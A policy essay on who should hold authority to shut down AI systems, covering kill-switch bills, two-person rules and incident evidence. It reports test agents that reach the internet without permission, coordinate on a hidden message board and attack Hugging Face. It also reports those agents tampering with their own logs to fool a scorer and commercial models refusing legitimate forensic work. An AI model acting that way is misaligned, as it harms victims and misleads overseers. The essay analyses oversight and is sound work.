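A company that halts its main product loses money immediately, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. In July the harm fell on Hugging Face, which could not order OpenAI to stop. A public official loses no revenue when a model goes offline and can consider the victims' interests.

The company also judges how dangerous its own product is. California Governor Newsom compares this to letting the fox guard the henhouse in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Hiring outside auditors only partly solves the problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies to keep getting work. The November report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.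 Independent auditors would also help a public trigger holder, who would otherwise rely mainly on the company's account of events.

Some of the arguments for the AI Kill Switch Act support requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI, but not giving the government the power to order a shutdown. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI agents with more if developers can stop them. But a company could have that ability and decide for itself when to use it. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the poll was about whether companies must have this capability, not whether a cabinet secretary should give the order to use it.

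Connor Leahy, who heads the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, says the government must be able to shut down AI systems when they threaten national security. The events of June suggest that it already can, to some extent. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The lack of a framework is the best reason to pass a law, even for people who distrust the government. The June order had no published finding and no set procedure for appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a finding, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. But it would not repeal the export law the government used in June, so officials could still use that law when the new one seemed inconvenient.

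### The case against

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches without settling who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who would use the switch and reasonably clear about what it would shut off. Their criticism is fairest on when a shutdown would be justified, because a "loss-of-control scenario" could mean almost any serious misbehaviour or a trivial one. This vagueness matters less if officials can use the power only after a company has refused to act, since the company then has a chance to explain what happened.

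Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that, under the California and federal proposals, an official might order a shutdown using a procedure nobody has tested. California's recommendation that developers demonstrate their shutdowns partly addresses this. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the capacity to shut systems down but does not explicitly require a drill. It also gives the government 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, so companies might have to comply with the rules for up to three months before they see any guidance.

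Officials may also not know enough to use the power well. The Secretary of Homeland Security does not run AI models, and under the AI Kill Switch Act a company could wait 15 days before reporting an incident. Even California's 48-hour reporting deadline would be too slow for an attack that spreads as fast as the one in July. An official with shutdown power is therefore unlikely to be the first to act, whichever bill passes. The power would be more useful later, if a company kept a dangerous system running for days or restarted it too soon.

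A ballot initiative proposed in California would give the power to specialists instead of a politician. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026) describes a commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. The commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, so unlike the Secretary, it would not have to wait for an incident. But seven people take longer to decide than one, and appointed experts may still depend on the company for the facts.

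Political pressure could distort the decision in either direction. The Secretary of Homeland Security serves at the president's pleasure, so the White House could order the secretary to halt a model because its developer had offended the president, or to spare one whose developer had not. State officials are no less political. Many people expect Newsom to run for president, and he attacked Donald Trump when he announced his plan. That does not make the plan wrong, but a governor who is campaigning might find it hard to judge calmly whether a famous company's product has to go offline.

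A shutdown would also disrupt the work of people who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that businesses are concerned about continuity if the government halts a model they depend on. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this. Officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, and an order could slow a model or suspend some users instead of switching it off. Companies that halt their own models cause the same disruption, but they usually know better than officials what their customers use the models for.

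### Why Britain refused

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. According to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the reason was that the danger would come from superintelligent systems created in the United States, so Britain could give up some of the benefits of AI and still be exposed to most of the risk.

This is a strong argument against expecting a British shutdown power to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, but a weaker one against having such a power for smaller emergencies. Although Britain cannot switch off a server in Virginia, it could order a company to halt a system running in a British data centre or to stop providing a dangerous service to British users. The European Union already takes this approach to foreign providers, under threat of fines.

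Britain's dependence on American companies can also be a reason for it to have its own rules. A British shutdown power would let ministers act on a danger that the US government had decided to tolerate, at least for systems and users within their reach. It would not have restored access for British users of Anthropic's models when the US government cut them off in June.

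## How many people should have to agree

Proposals to let the government shut down AI systems differ on how many people would have to agree. The AI Kill Switch Act would let one Secretary give the order, while California's proposed ballot initiative would give that power to a seven-member commission. Companies face the same choice. The best-known rule requiring more than one person comes from nuclear weapons. Nobody may handle a warhead alone, although in the United States one person may order its use.

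### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, both must have passed a reliability screening, know the task, and be able to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons exists to stop one person from tampering with a weapon or making a mistake that nobody catches. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required units to mark "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical parts. Anyone who was alone in such a zone and had the opportunity to tamper broke the rule, even if they touched nothing. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* covers other crucial assets as well as nuclear explosives.

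A similar rule governs the launch of land-based missiles. In each launch control centre, two officers must turn a key and three switches simultaneously to send one "launch vote" to the missile. A launch requires votes from two separate crews, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. Several crews can also override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch.

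American practice requires two people for access to nuclear weapons and for carrying out a launch, but only one to decide on it. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers may question whether an order is legal, but this is more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the policy to a 1948 National Security Council document, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

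Speed is the main reason for leaving the decision to launch US nuclear weapons to one person. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that sole authority was also meant, in part, to keep rogue commanders from launching weapons on their own.

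### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver studied the conflict between these aims, which is known as the always/never problem. A lock that keeps a thief from using a weapon may also keep a legitimate crew from using it in time. The missile crews' procedure is a compromise, since one crew acting alone can neither launch a missile nor prevent a launch.

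An emergency shutdown involves the same conflict between missed stops and false stops. The two-person rule makes an action harder, which is useful when the action is dangerous and doing nothing is usually safe, as with a nuclear warhead. In an AI emergency, shutting down the agent is usually the safe course, because it keeps working until someone stops it. A company that copied the nuclear rule would make this safe action harder by requiring a second person to agree to it.

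The Air Force's instruction treated stopping a procedure differently from carrying one out. Members of a two-person team had to take immediate steps to stop an incorrect procedure. If the colleague making the mistake had to agree, that colleague could block the stop. The instruction also let staff depart from the two-person rule when an emergency posed an immediate threat to people's safety or to a weapon's security.

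### Three people and an alarm

A simple calculation shows how much the number of people who must agree matters. Suppose three people are each authorised to judge whether a system should stop, and they judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For illustration, assume that each recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8 and wrongly sees one with probability 0.02.

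If three people judge independently, each with a 0.8 chance of recognising a real emergency and a 0.02 chance of raising a false alarm, the number who must agree changes how often the group makes each kind of error. When any one of them can stop the system, the group fails to act in a real emergency only if all three miss it. It therefore stops the system with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, but the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.059. When all three must agree, the chance of stopping the system in a real emergency falls to 0.8³, or 0.512. When at least two must agree, it is the chance that exactly two recognise the emergency plus the chance that all three do, which is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 0.896.

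The table applies these rules to 10,000 alerts, of which one in a hundred is a real emergency.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a real emergency | Chance of a false stop when there is none | Missed stops in 10,000 alerts | False stops in 10,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, acting alone | 0.8 | 0.02 | 20 | 198 |
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.059 | 0.8 | 582 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.0012 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
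| All three | 0.512 | 0.000008 | 48.8 | 0.08 |

The two-of-three rule produces fewer missed stops and fewer false stops than one person would. Nearly nine in ten of its stops are justified, compared with about one in seven when anyone may act. But it misses about ten emergencies in 10,000 alerts, while the any-one rule misses about one. Over those alerts, letting anyone act prevents 9.6 missed stops but adds about 570 false ones. It is therefore the better rule if a missed stop is at least about 59 times as harmful as a false one.

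A false stop of an internal test run wastes some hours of computing and annoys a researcher. A missed stop could easily cost 59 times as much. In July, OpenAI missed one, which led to a break-in at another company, a long investigation and a delay to OpenAI's most advanced models. For a model that serves millions of customers, a false stop is far more expensive, and only a severe emergency would cost 59 times as much.

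The break-even point also depends on how often alerts are real. If one alert in ten is real, a missed stop has to be only about five times as bad as a false one before the any-one rule is better. If one in a thousand is real, it has to be about 600 times as bad. A company can therefore let one person act on a specific, reliable alert and require a second person to agree before acting on a vague one.

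Requiring all three to agree is hard to justify on these figures, because it would beat the two-of-three rule only if a false stop were more than three times as harmful as a missed one.

### Why a split vote matters

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985) analyses the same trade-off by comparing two ways of choosing projects when everyone makes mistakes. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept a project, so the second can still accept one that the first rejects. In a hierarchy, a lower office and then a higher office must both approve the project. If each firm or office accepts a given project with probability *p*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and the hierarchy with probability *p*².

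The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than the hierarchy. If the "project" is a shutdown, either of two people can order it in the polyarchy, while both must agree in the hierarchy. With the probabilities used above, the polyarchy orders a shutdown in 96% of real emergencies and the hierarchy in 64%.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two arrangements give different results only when people disagree about whether to stop. A company should therefore ask what usually causes a split verdict. In the example with three people, when exactly one wants to stop, there are about 59 false alarms for every real emergency, which is where the break-even figure comes from. When two colleagues have looked at the evidence and seen nothing wrong, that is strong evidence that the third is mistaken.

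But a person may be alone in calling for a shutdown because the others are asleep. If nobody else has looked, one person's judgement that there is an emergency is right about 29% of the time, compared with less than 2% when two colleagues have looked and disagreed. A rule that counts an absent colleague as a vote against stopping treats these two situations as the same. A more sensible rule would let one person act whenever the others have not yet given a view.

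People may also change their behaviour to suit the rule. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, decision-makers set a higher bar when nobody will recheck their decision than when a second office will. Someone who can halt a service alone may hesitate longer, while someone who needs a colleague to confirm may raise the alarm more readily. The rules then differ less in practice than they do in the table. In extreme cases, each person relies on the other to check carefully.

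A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), examines how much agreement a committee should require, weighing the benefit of more opinions against the cost of obtaining them. In an emergency, the main drawback of seeking more opinions is delay. The table doesn't include this delay, which counts against any rule that makes one person wait for another.

### Shared information, absence and pressure

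Real colleagues rarely judge independently. If all three read the same monitoring screen and always reach the same verdict, every rule performs like one person, stopping 0.8 of emergencies with a false-stop rate of 0.02. If they judge alike half the time and independently otherwise, the any-one rule stops 0.896 of emergencies instead of 0.992, and false stops under the two-of-three rule become about nine times as common as with full independence. Both rules therefore protect less well than they seemed to, but the break-even figure stays at 59 because the differences between them in emergencies stopped and in false stops shrink by the same proportion.

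Relying on shared information is especially risky with AI agents, because an agent may be able to alter it. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the model sends its operator false logs. Three people who depend on those logs will all miss the attack, whatever the voting rule. Giving one of them a separate source, such as network traffic recorded on a system the agent cannot reach, would help more than adding a fourth person who reads the same logs.

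Stricter rules lose the most when people can't be reached. Suppose that at night each of the three can be reached only half the time, and that not answering counts as a vote to keep the AI running. The any-one rule still stops 78.4% of emergencies, while the two-of-three rule stops 35.2% and the unanimous rule 6.4%. A sole holder can be unavailable too. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held the card with his nuclear codes, and Knight-Boyle writes that the FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin.

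If pressure from a manager leads two junior staff to copy the manager's decision, every rule again performs the same as one person deciding alone. If the manager opposes a shutdown and each junior who wants one gives way half the time, the any-one rule stops 64% of emergencies and the two-of-three rule stops 16%. The unanimous rule stops none, because the manager can veto the shutdown.

In the 1977 Tenerife collision, the deadliest accident in aviation history, a junior officer doubted the captain's decision but did not insist, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. They write that a captain must now answer a co-pilot's doubt. Pressure to defer to a superior is less likely to prevent a shutdown if each person can order one alone than if they must vote, because one person who stands firm is enough.

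A manager may also want to order a false stop to sabotage a rival team's project. The any-one rule lets the manager do this alone, while the two-of-three rule requires an accomplice. Letting one person act therefore works best when the stop is short and someone else reviews it soon afterwards.

### The unilateralist's curse

The more people who can act alone, the more likely one of them is to act wrongly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take some step regardless of what the others think. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has only an imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If the step is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value will take it, even when everyone else has judged correctly.

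The problem in the model comes from letting the most optimistic estimate decide, even though nobody is selfish or biased. In one example, the errors in people's estimates of a step's value follow a bell curve, and the step is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error. With only four people, the chance that someone takes the step is about one in two.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Letting anyone stop an AI system creates the same problem, because the system runs only as long as nobody objects. The most alarmed person then decides whether it shuts down, so some shutdowns will be unnecessary.

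In the three-person example, the any-one rule causes a false stop in 6% of the cases where there is no emergency. With ten holders the figure is 18%, and with thirty it is 45%. Three independent holders already stop 99% of real emergencies, so adding more adds little except false stops. This is a good argument for giving the authority to two or three people on each shift instead of the whole engineering department. Anyone else can still recommend a stop.

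Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The group can share its evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which helps most when the members know different things. Each member can also demand stronger evidence before acting, after considering what it would mean if all the others disagreed. In a worked example, someone deciding alone should act on any estimated benefit above zero, while each of four people should act only if the estimate is at least as large as the typical error. The group could also hold a majority vote.

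The simplest remedy in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" is to let one member of the group decide for everyone. In the paper's model, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, works almost as well as much more sophisticated methods. A company can apply the same principle by naming one duty officer per shift, chosen on better grounds. The decision then no longer falls to whoever is most inclined to trigger a shutdown, and no meeting is needed, although the officer's own blind spots remain.

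Several limits on the unilateralist's curse apply to shutdowns. The curse is milder when people can undo the action, as they can after halting a test run for an hour. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that when people already have other reasons not to act alone, the curse may bring the group closer to the right amount of action. A company that loses money whenever its product is offline probably has such a bias against stopping. They also have doubts about conformity because dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and a vote among the people with access to them would probably have stopped him.

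Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society's institutions already manage many such situations. For example, a chemist can propose a drug that may have side effects, because later trials are designed to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. But he is concerned with companies that release something harmful to many people, which supports requiring wide agreement before a release but not before a halt.

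### Launch polls and range safety officers

Spaceflight uses both group and individual authority. Before lift-off, the controllers responsible for different parts of the mission say in turn whether they are ready, and a single "no-go" delays the launch. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "Nobody has to win the argument" for that to happen.

A launch poll requires unanimity to proceed, so any one controller can stop the launch. Sah and Stiglitz point out more generally that the two forms of organisation reverse roles when people cast vetoes instead of approvals. The poll suits a launch because waiting is usually safe and each controller watches something different. If the controller responsible for the engines objects, the approval of a colleague watching the weather is little reason to dismiss the objection. A lone objection is therefore much stronger evidence than it would be from one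 of three people reading the same screen.

Before starting a risky test, AI companies could hold a poll like the one held before a rocket launch, with the security team, the researchers and the monitoring staff each able to refuse. The poll would be much less useful once the agents are running, because they would keep acting while people answered.

The decision to destroy a rocket in flight has traditionally belonged to one person, the range safety officer, whose job is to protect people on the ground. The officer is not part of the team flying the rocket and does not need the team's consent. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the range safety officer destroyed them.

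Destroying a rocket is irreversible, but one officer makes the decision alone because there is no time to find a second person and failing to act could kill people in a town below. In place of a second person's check, the officer follows criteria set before the launch and has no stake in whether the mission succeeds. An AI company's duty officer could have the same safeguards, but only if the company writes the criteria in advance and does not let the team running the experiment choose or reward the officer. Many rockets now carry automatic systems that make the decision instead.

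### Which decisions suit one person and which suit two

One person should be able to halt a test run, cut an agent's access to its tools or briefly suspend part of a public service. These stops are easy to reverse and a mistaken one loses the company an hour or two, but delay can be very harmful. Whoever orders the stop should tell a colleague immediately, and the system should stay off while the colleague looks at the evidence.

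Two people should have to agree to a stop that is long, very broad or hard to undo, such as withdrawing a public model for weeks or cutting the power to a data centre that other firms share. One person can usually contain the immediate danger with a smaller stop while a second considers the larger one. Critics of the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons make a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service describes wide agreement that a president would have no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack, but some argue that there would be time in less extreme circumstances.

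Any rule that requires two people to agree should name at least three who qualify. In the example above, requiring agreement from two named people stops 64% of real emergencies. Requiring agreement from any two of three stops 89.6%, and false stops remain rare. If Anthropic also gave shutdown decisions to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, it would need to name a third person.

The nuclear rule fits best when applied to the shutdown controls themselves because, as with a warhead, acting is dangerous and doing nothing is safe. Nobody should be able to disable the monitoring, remove a trigger holder's access or change the code that carries out a stop unless a second person who understands the change is present. A second approval also makes sense before a halted system runs again. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and require "two keys" before a company lets a system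 act faster than people can respond, because nobody could intervene afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act requires different numbers of people for different actions. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, and the Act does not require a colleague's consent. But if the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before an organisation acts on it. This does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. The second confirmation protects someone who might be wrongly accused, and an overseer does not need it to switch the system off. Neither the interruption requirement nor the two-person check applies yet.

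## Why shutdowns come late or not at all

Rules on how many people must agree to a shutdown matter only if somebody tries to order one. In most publicly recorded AI incidents, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. In some cases people lacked the power to stop it, and in others they had that power but did not use it.

### What happened in 1,400 AI incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop a fixed set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. He registered his rules for settling disagreements after looking at a preview of 200 incidents but before applying them to the whole set. He decided the hard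 cases himself.

He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A cut-off built into the system, which is what most people imagine a kill switch to be, stopped it in only 32.

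Perez counts only stops that interrupted a harm in progress, so the 80% figure does not mean that somebody hesitated in four cases out of five. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as having no stop because the collision was already over.

Perez also asked what could have stopped each system, and found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In another 506, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop it, and in the remaining 126, nobody had built the technology to do so. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and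 racial skew for years, but nobody had set up a way to review, suspend or withdraw it.

Of these 632 cases, authority was the missing element in 92% of those with economic harm, 90% of those with societal harm and 83% of those with informational harm, but only 20% of those with physical harm. These counts, calculated from Perez's rates and totals, show that the system's autonomy made a similar difference.

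| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Perez emphasises that for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the technology to stop them was missing more often than the authority. But somebody could have stopped most of the agentic systems that nobody stopped (47 of 82).

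Few of these systems resembled the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic systems, and only six of the 30 that lacked the necessary technology were software agents. He found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. His data end before the July attack.

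The study has other limitations. A company that quietly stops a system before it does any harm is unlikely to appear in the database, so the true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops is probably higher than 20%. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. That 60% is equivalent to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, he changed their answers for five.

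The finding about missing authority also depends on his decision to classify deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either. A reader who disagrees would move many of the 506 cases into the technology column. The autonomy figures rest on his least reliable classification, so the count of 47 unused stops is rough.

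The study cannot show why people left a stop unused or went without the authority they needed. Accident investigations give more detail.

### The platforms that kept pumping

On 6 July 1988 an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people, according to *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990). Pipelines connected Piper to two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, whose crews could see the fire but kept pumping oil and gas towards it. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that the crews did not feel they had the authority to shut down production without instructions from shore.

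The manager of Piper could not give those instructions. According to BTW Media, each platform's operator controlled its own shutdown, even though the pipelines made the platforms depend on one another. Texaco ran Tartan, while Occidental ran both Claymore and Piper. The people in danger therefore had no authority over the other two platforms, where staff could have stopped but believed they needed permission.

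The gas line from Tartan ruptured about twenty minutes after the first explosion, and the line from Claymore an hour after that, according to *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*. An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper Alpha. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large amount of gas already in the three high-pressure pipelines.

A cloud company could be in the same position as the Claymore crew. Its staff might notice a customer's agent attacking somebody else through their servers and be able to disconnect it, but wait for the customer to agree. Instructions that the agent has already sent may also still take effect after a halt, just as gas remains in a pipeline after the pumps stop. However, the crews of Tartan and Claymore could see a platform burning, while an agent's traffic may look like ordinary business. A mistaken disconnection is also usually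 much easier to reverse than the shutdown of an oil platform, so waiting for permission is harder to justify.

### Two people in charge of one rig

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, off Louisiana, killing eleven people. The rig had an emergency disconnect system designed to seal the well and release the rig from it, which would have cut off the gas feeding the fire. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a confused attempt to use it.

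An offshore installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to a well, and the captain commanded it while it was travelling or in an emergency. After the explosions, nobody announced that the captain had taken over. The supervisor of the underwater equipment came to the bridge and told the captain he was disconnecting the rig from the well. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting, but the supervisor went to the control panel and pressed the button anyway. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived, and the captain asked him for permission to disconnect. Investigators found that the captain did not know he had the authority to disconnect without it.

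The rig's operations manual gave the captain "overriding authority" over safety and explained how to announce a change of command. But Johnson, a hearing witness, acknowledged that his company had no written policies on the handover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010). He said, "It never occurred to me to ask," when questioned about the importance of knowing who is in charge in an emergency.

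The confusion probably did not change the outcome. The system had no hydraulic power, so the supervisor's command never left the control panel, and an immediate order from the captain would probably have failed too. The failure to shut down the engines may have mattered more, because running engines could ignite the gas. When gas alarms sounded on the bridge, the officer on watch had the controls to stop the engines, but nobody had trained her to do so or told her of a procedure. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that an immediate engine shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine room, though the rig could then have drifted and damaged its connection to the well.

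Authority over an AI test may also need to change hands partway through. Researchers normally run an experiment, but security staff may need to take over if it turns into an intrusion, and somebody has to declare that it has. The explosions on the rig at least made the emergency obvious. An AI company may have only an ambiguous alert, and the people who need to agree on its meaning may be at home in different cities. But halting a test run is far less risky than shutting down a drilling rig's engines, so an AI company has less reason to wait until everyone is sure who is in command.

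### Authority that nobody uses

Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. They have the authority, the training and an explicit rule, yet they do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Perez takes the figure from a 2017 study by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation.

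Most unstable approaches presumably end in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that they can usually continue. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Staff who monitor AI systems may also learn to continue if most of their alerts turn out to be harmless. An engineer may be even less likely than a pilot to stop, because a pilot who continues is risking their own life, while an engineer who lets a test run continue is usually risking other people's property.

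The riders who passed the man trapped on the escalator at Davis station had no such training. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. About twenty minutes passed before anyone called for help, and a transit employee eventually stopped the escalator. The attempts to help suggest that indifference was not the whole problem. The two riders may not have thought of the marked button beside him.

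The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This fits the idea that people are more likely to use a stop they already know about, though one rescue does not prove that the campaign worked.

In an AI company, dozens of people may see a worrying alert in a shared channel, and each may assume that someone else is handling it or that only a manager is allowed to act. They have advantages over the riders because the company can train them and put one of them on duty, but the danger is harder to recognise than a man caught in a machine.

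### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew

During the attack on Hugging Face, several groups each had part of the information needed to stop it earlier. OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | Agents had reached the internet without permission, and at least one was using an improvised message board | That this would lead to an attack on another company |
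| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | A security test was behind the scanning of the internal network, and its agents were using a message board | How far the agents had already gone |
| 5 and 6 July | OpenAI's leaders for incident response | Someone or something had taken over an internal service | That the message board existed |
| 13 July | Hugging Face's security team | An intruder was in its systems | Whose agents they were |
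| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | That its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | A test run was behind a new alert | That it had anything to do with Hugging Face |

OpenAI's on-call staff found the message board in June, but a week later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it. The monitoring systems also failed to alert the researchers in charge of the evaluation to what their agents were doing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

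Hugging Face defended itself without knowing who was attacking. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the intruder's last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off its network access. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later, it still did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

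The companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI might have stopped its test runs before the agents took over part of its infrastructure on 19 July if the companies had compared evidence on the 17th, though it is unclear how much Hugging Face had found by then.

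Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the delay, because the on-call staff who advised against stopping the run on 27 June already knew that its agents were scanning the internal network. The incident may have ended sooner than others would. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted detection, and a hospital or a small business might have taken much longer to notice the intruder. OpenAI was also running a test with no customers, so nobody had to weigh the harm of interrupting a public service.

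### Why AI companies hesitate

Perez points out that whoever profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it. A company that halts a popular product can measure the revenue it loses each hour, but if the halt prevents harm, the person who ordered it may be unable to prove that it was necessary. OpenAI was also slow to stop its July evaluations, internal tests that earned no revenue directly, so removing the financial pressure would not by itself produce prompt shutdowns.

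Companies also worry that rivals will carry on while they stop. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which suggests that many of them doubt one company can slow down alone. This concern matters little for a halt of a few hours. It matters more when a company must stop work on a model for weeks, as OpenAI did on 25 July when it ended all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. Executives may be reluctant to start a short halt if they expect it to grow into a long one.

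Shutting down a model can be dangerous as well as expensive when customers depend on it. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and brings down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's water. The plants take days to restore, even after the agent is halted. If the agent also kept hospitals powered, halting it abruptly could cause a second emergency. The person in charge would have a good reason to hesitate, unless someone had prepared a way to run the grid without the agent.

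The evidence may also be hard to interpret. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. In other settings, an agent may drift from its task through steps that each seem reasonable, so no single step appears to justify stopping it. Such drift can sometimes be detected early. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps in advance.

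Investigators may also have too much to read. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, told Forlini that OpenAI's agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The tampering was meant to fool the program that scored the agents' test, but altered logs could also mislead a person deciding whether to stop the agents.

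Even when the facts are fairly clear, people may disagree about whether those facts meet a company's threshold. After the attack, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached OpenAI's highest danger level. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it was conducting a review.

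## Written triggers, stand-ins and a temporary stop for staff

A company can deal with most causes of delay before an incident begins. The first step is to write down the trigger conditions, because a deputy who doesn't know what counts as an emergency will hesitate as long as the person they replace.

### Trigger conditions that staff can observe

"Unacceptable risk" is a poor trigger condition because an on-call engineer must estimate both how likely a harm is and how much harm the company will tolerate, a question executives might debate for a week. "An agent in a sealed sandbox has connected to the internet" is far better because two engineers reading the same network log will usually agree on whether it happened.

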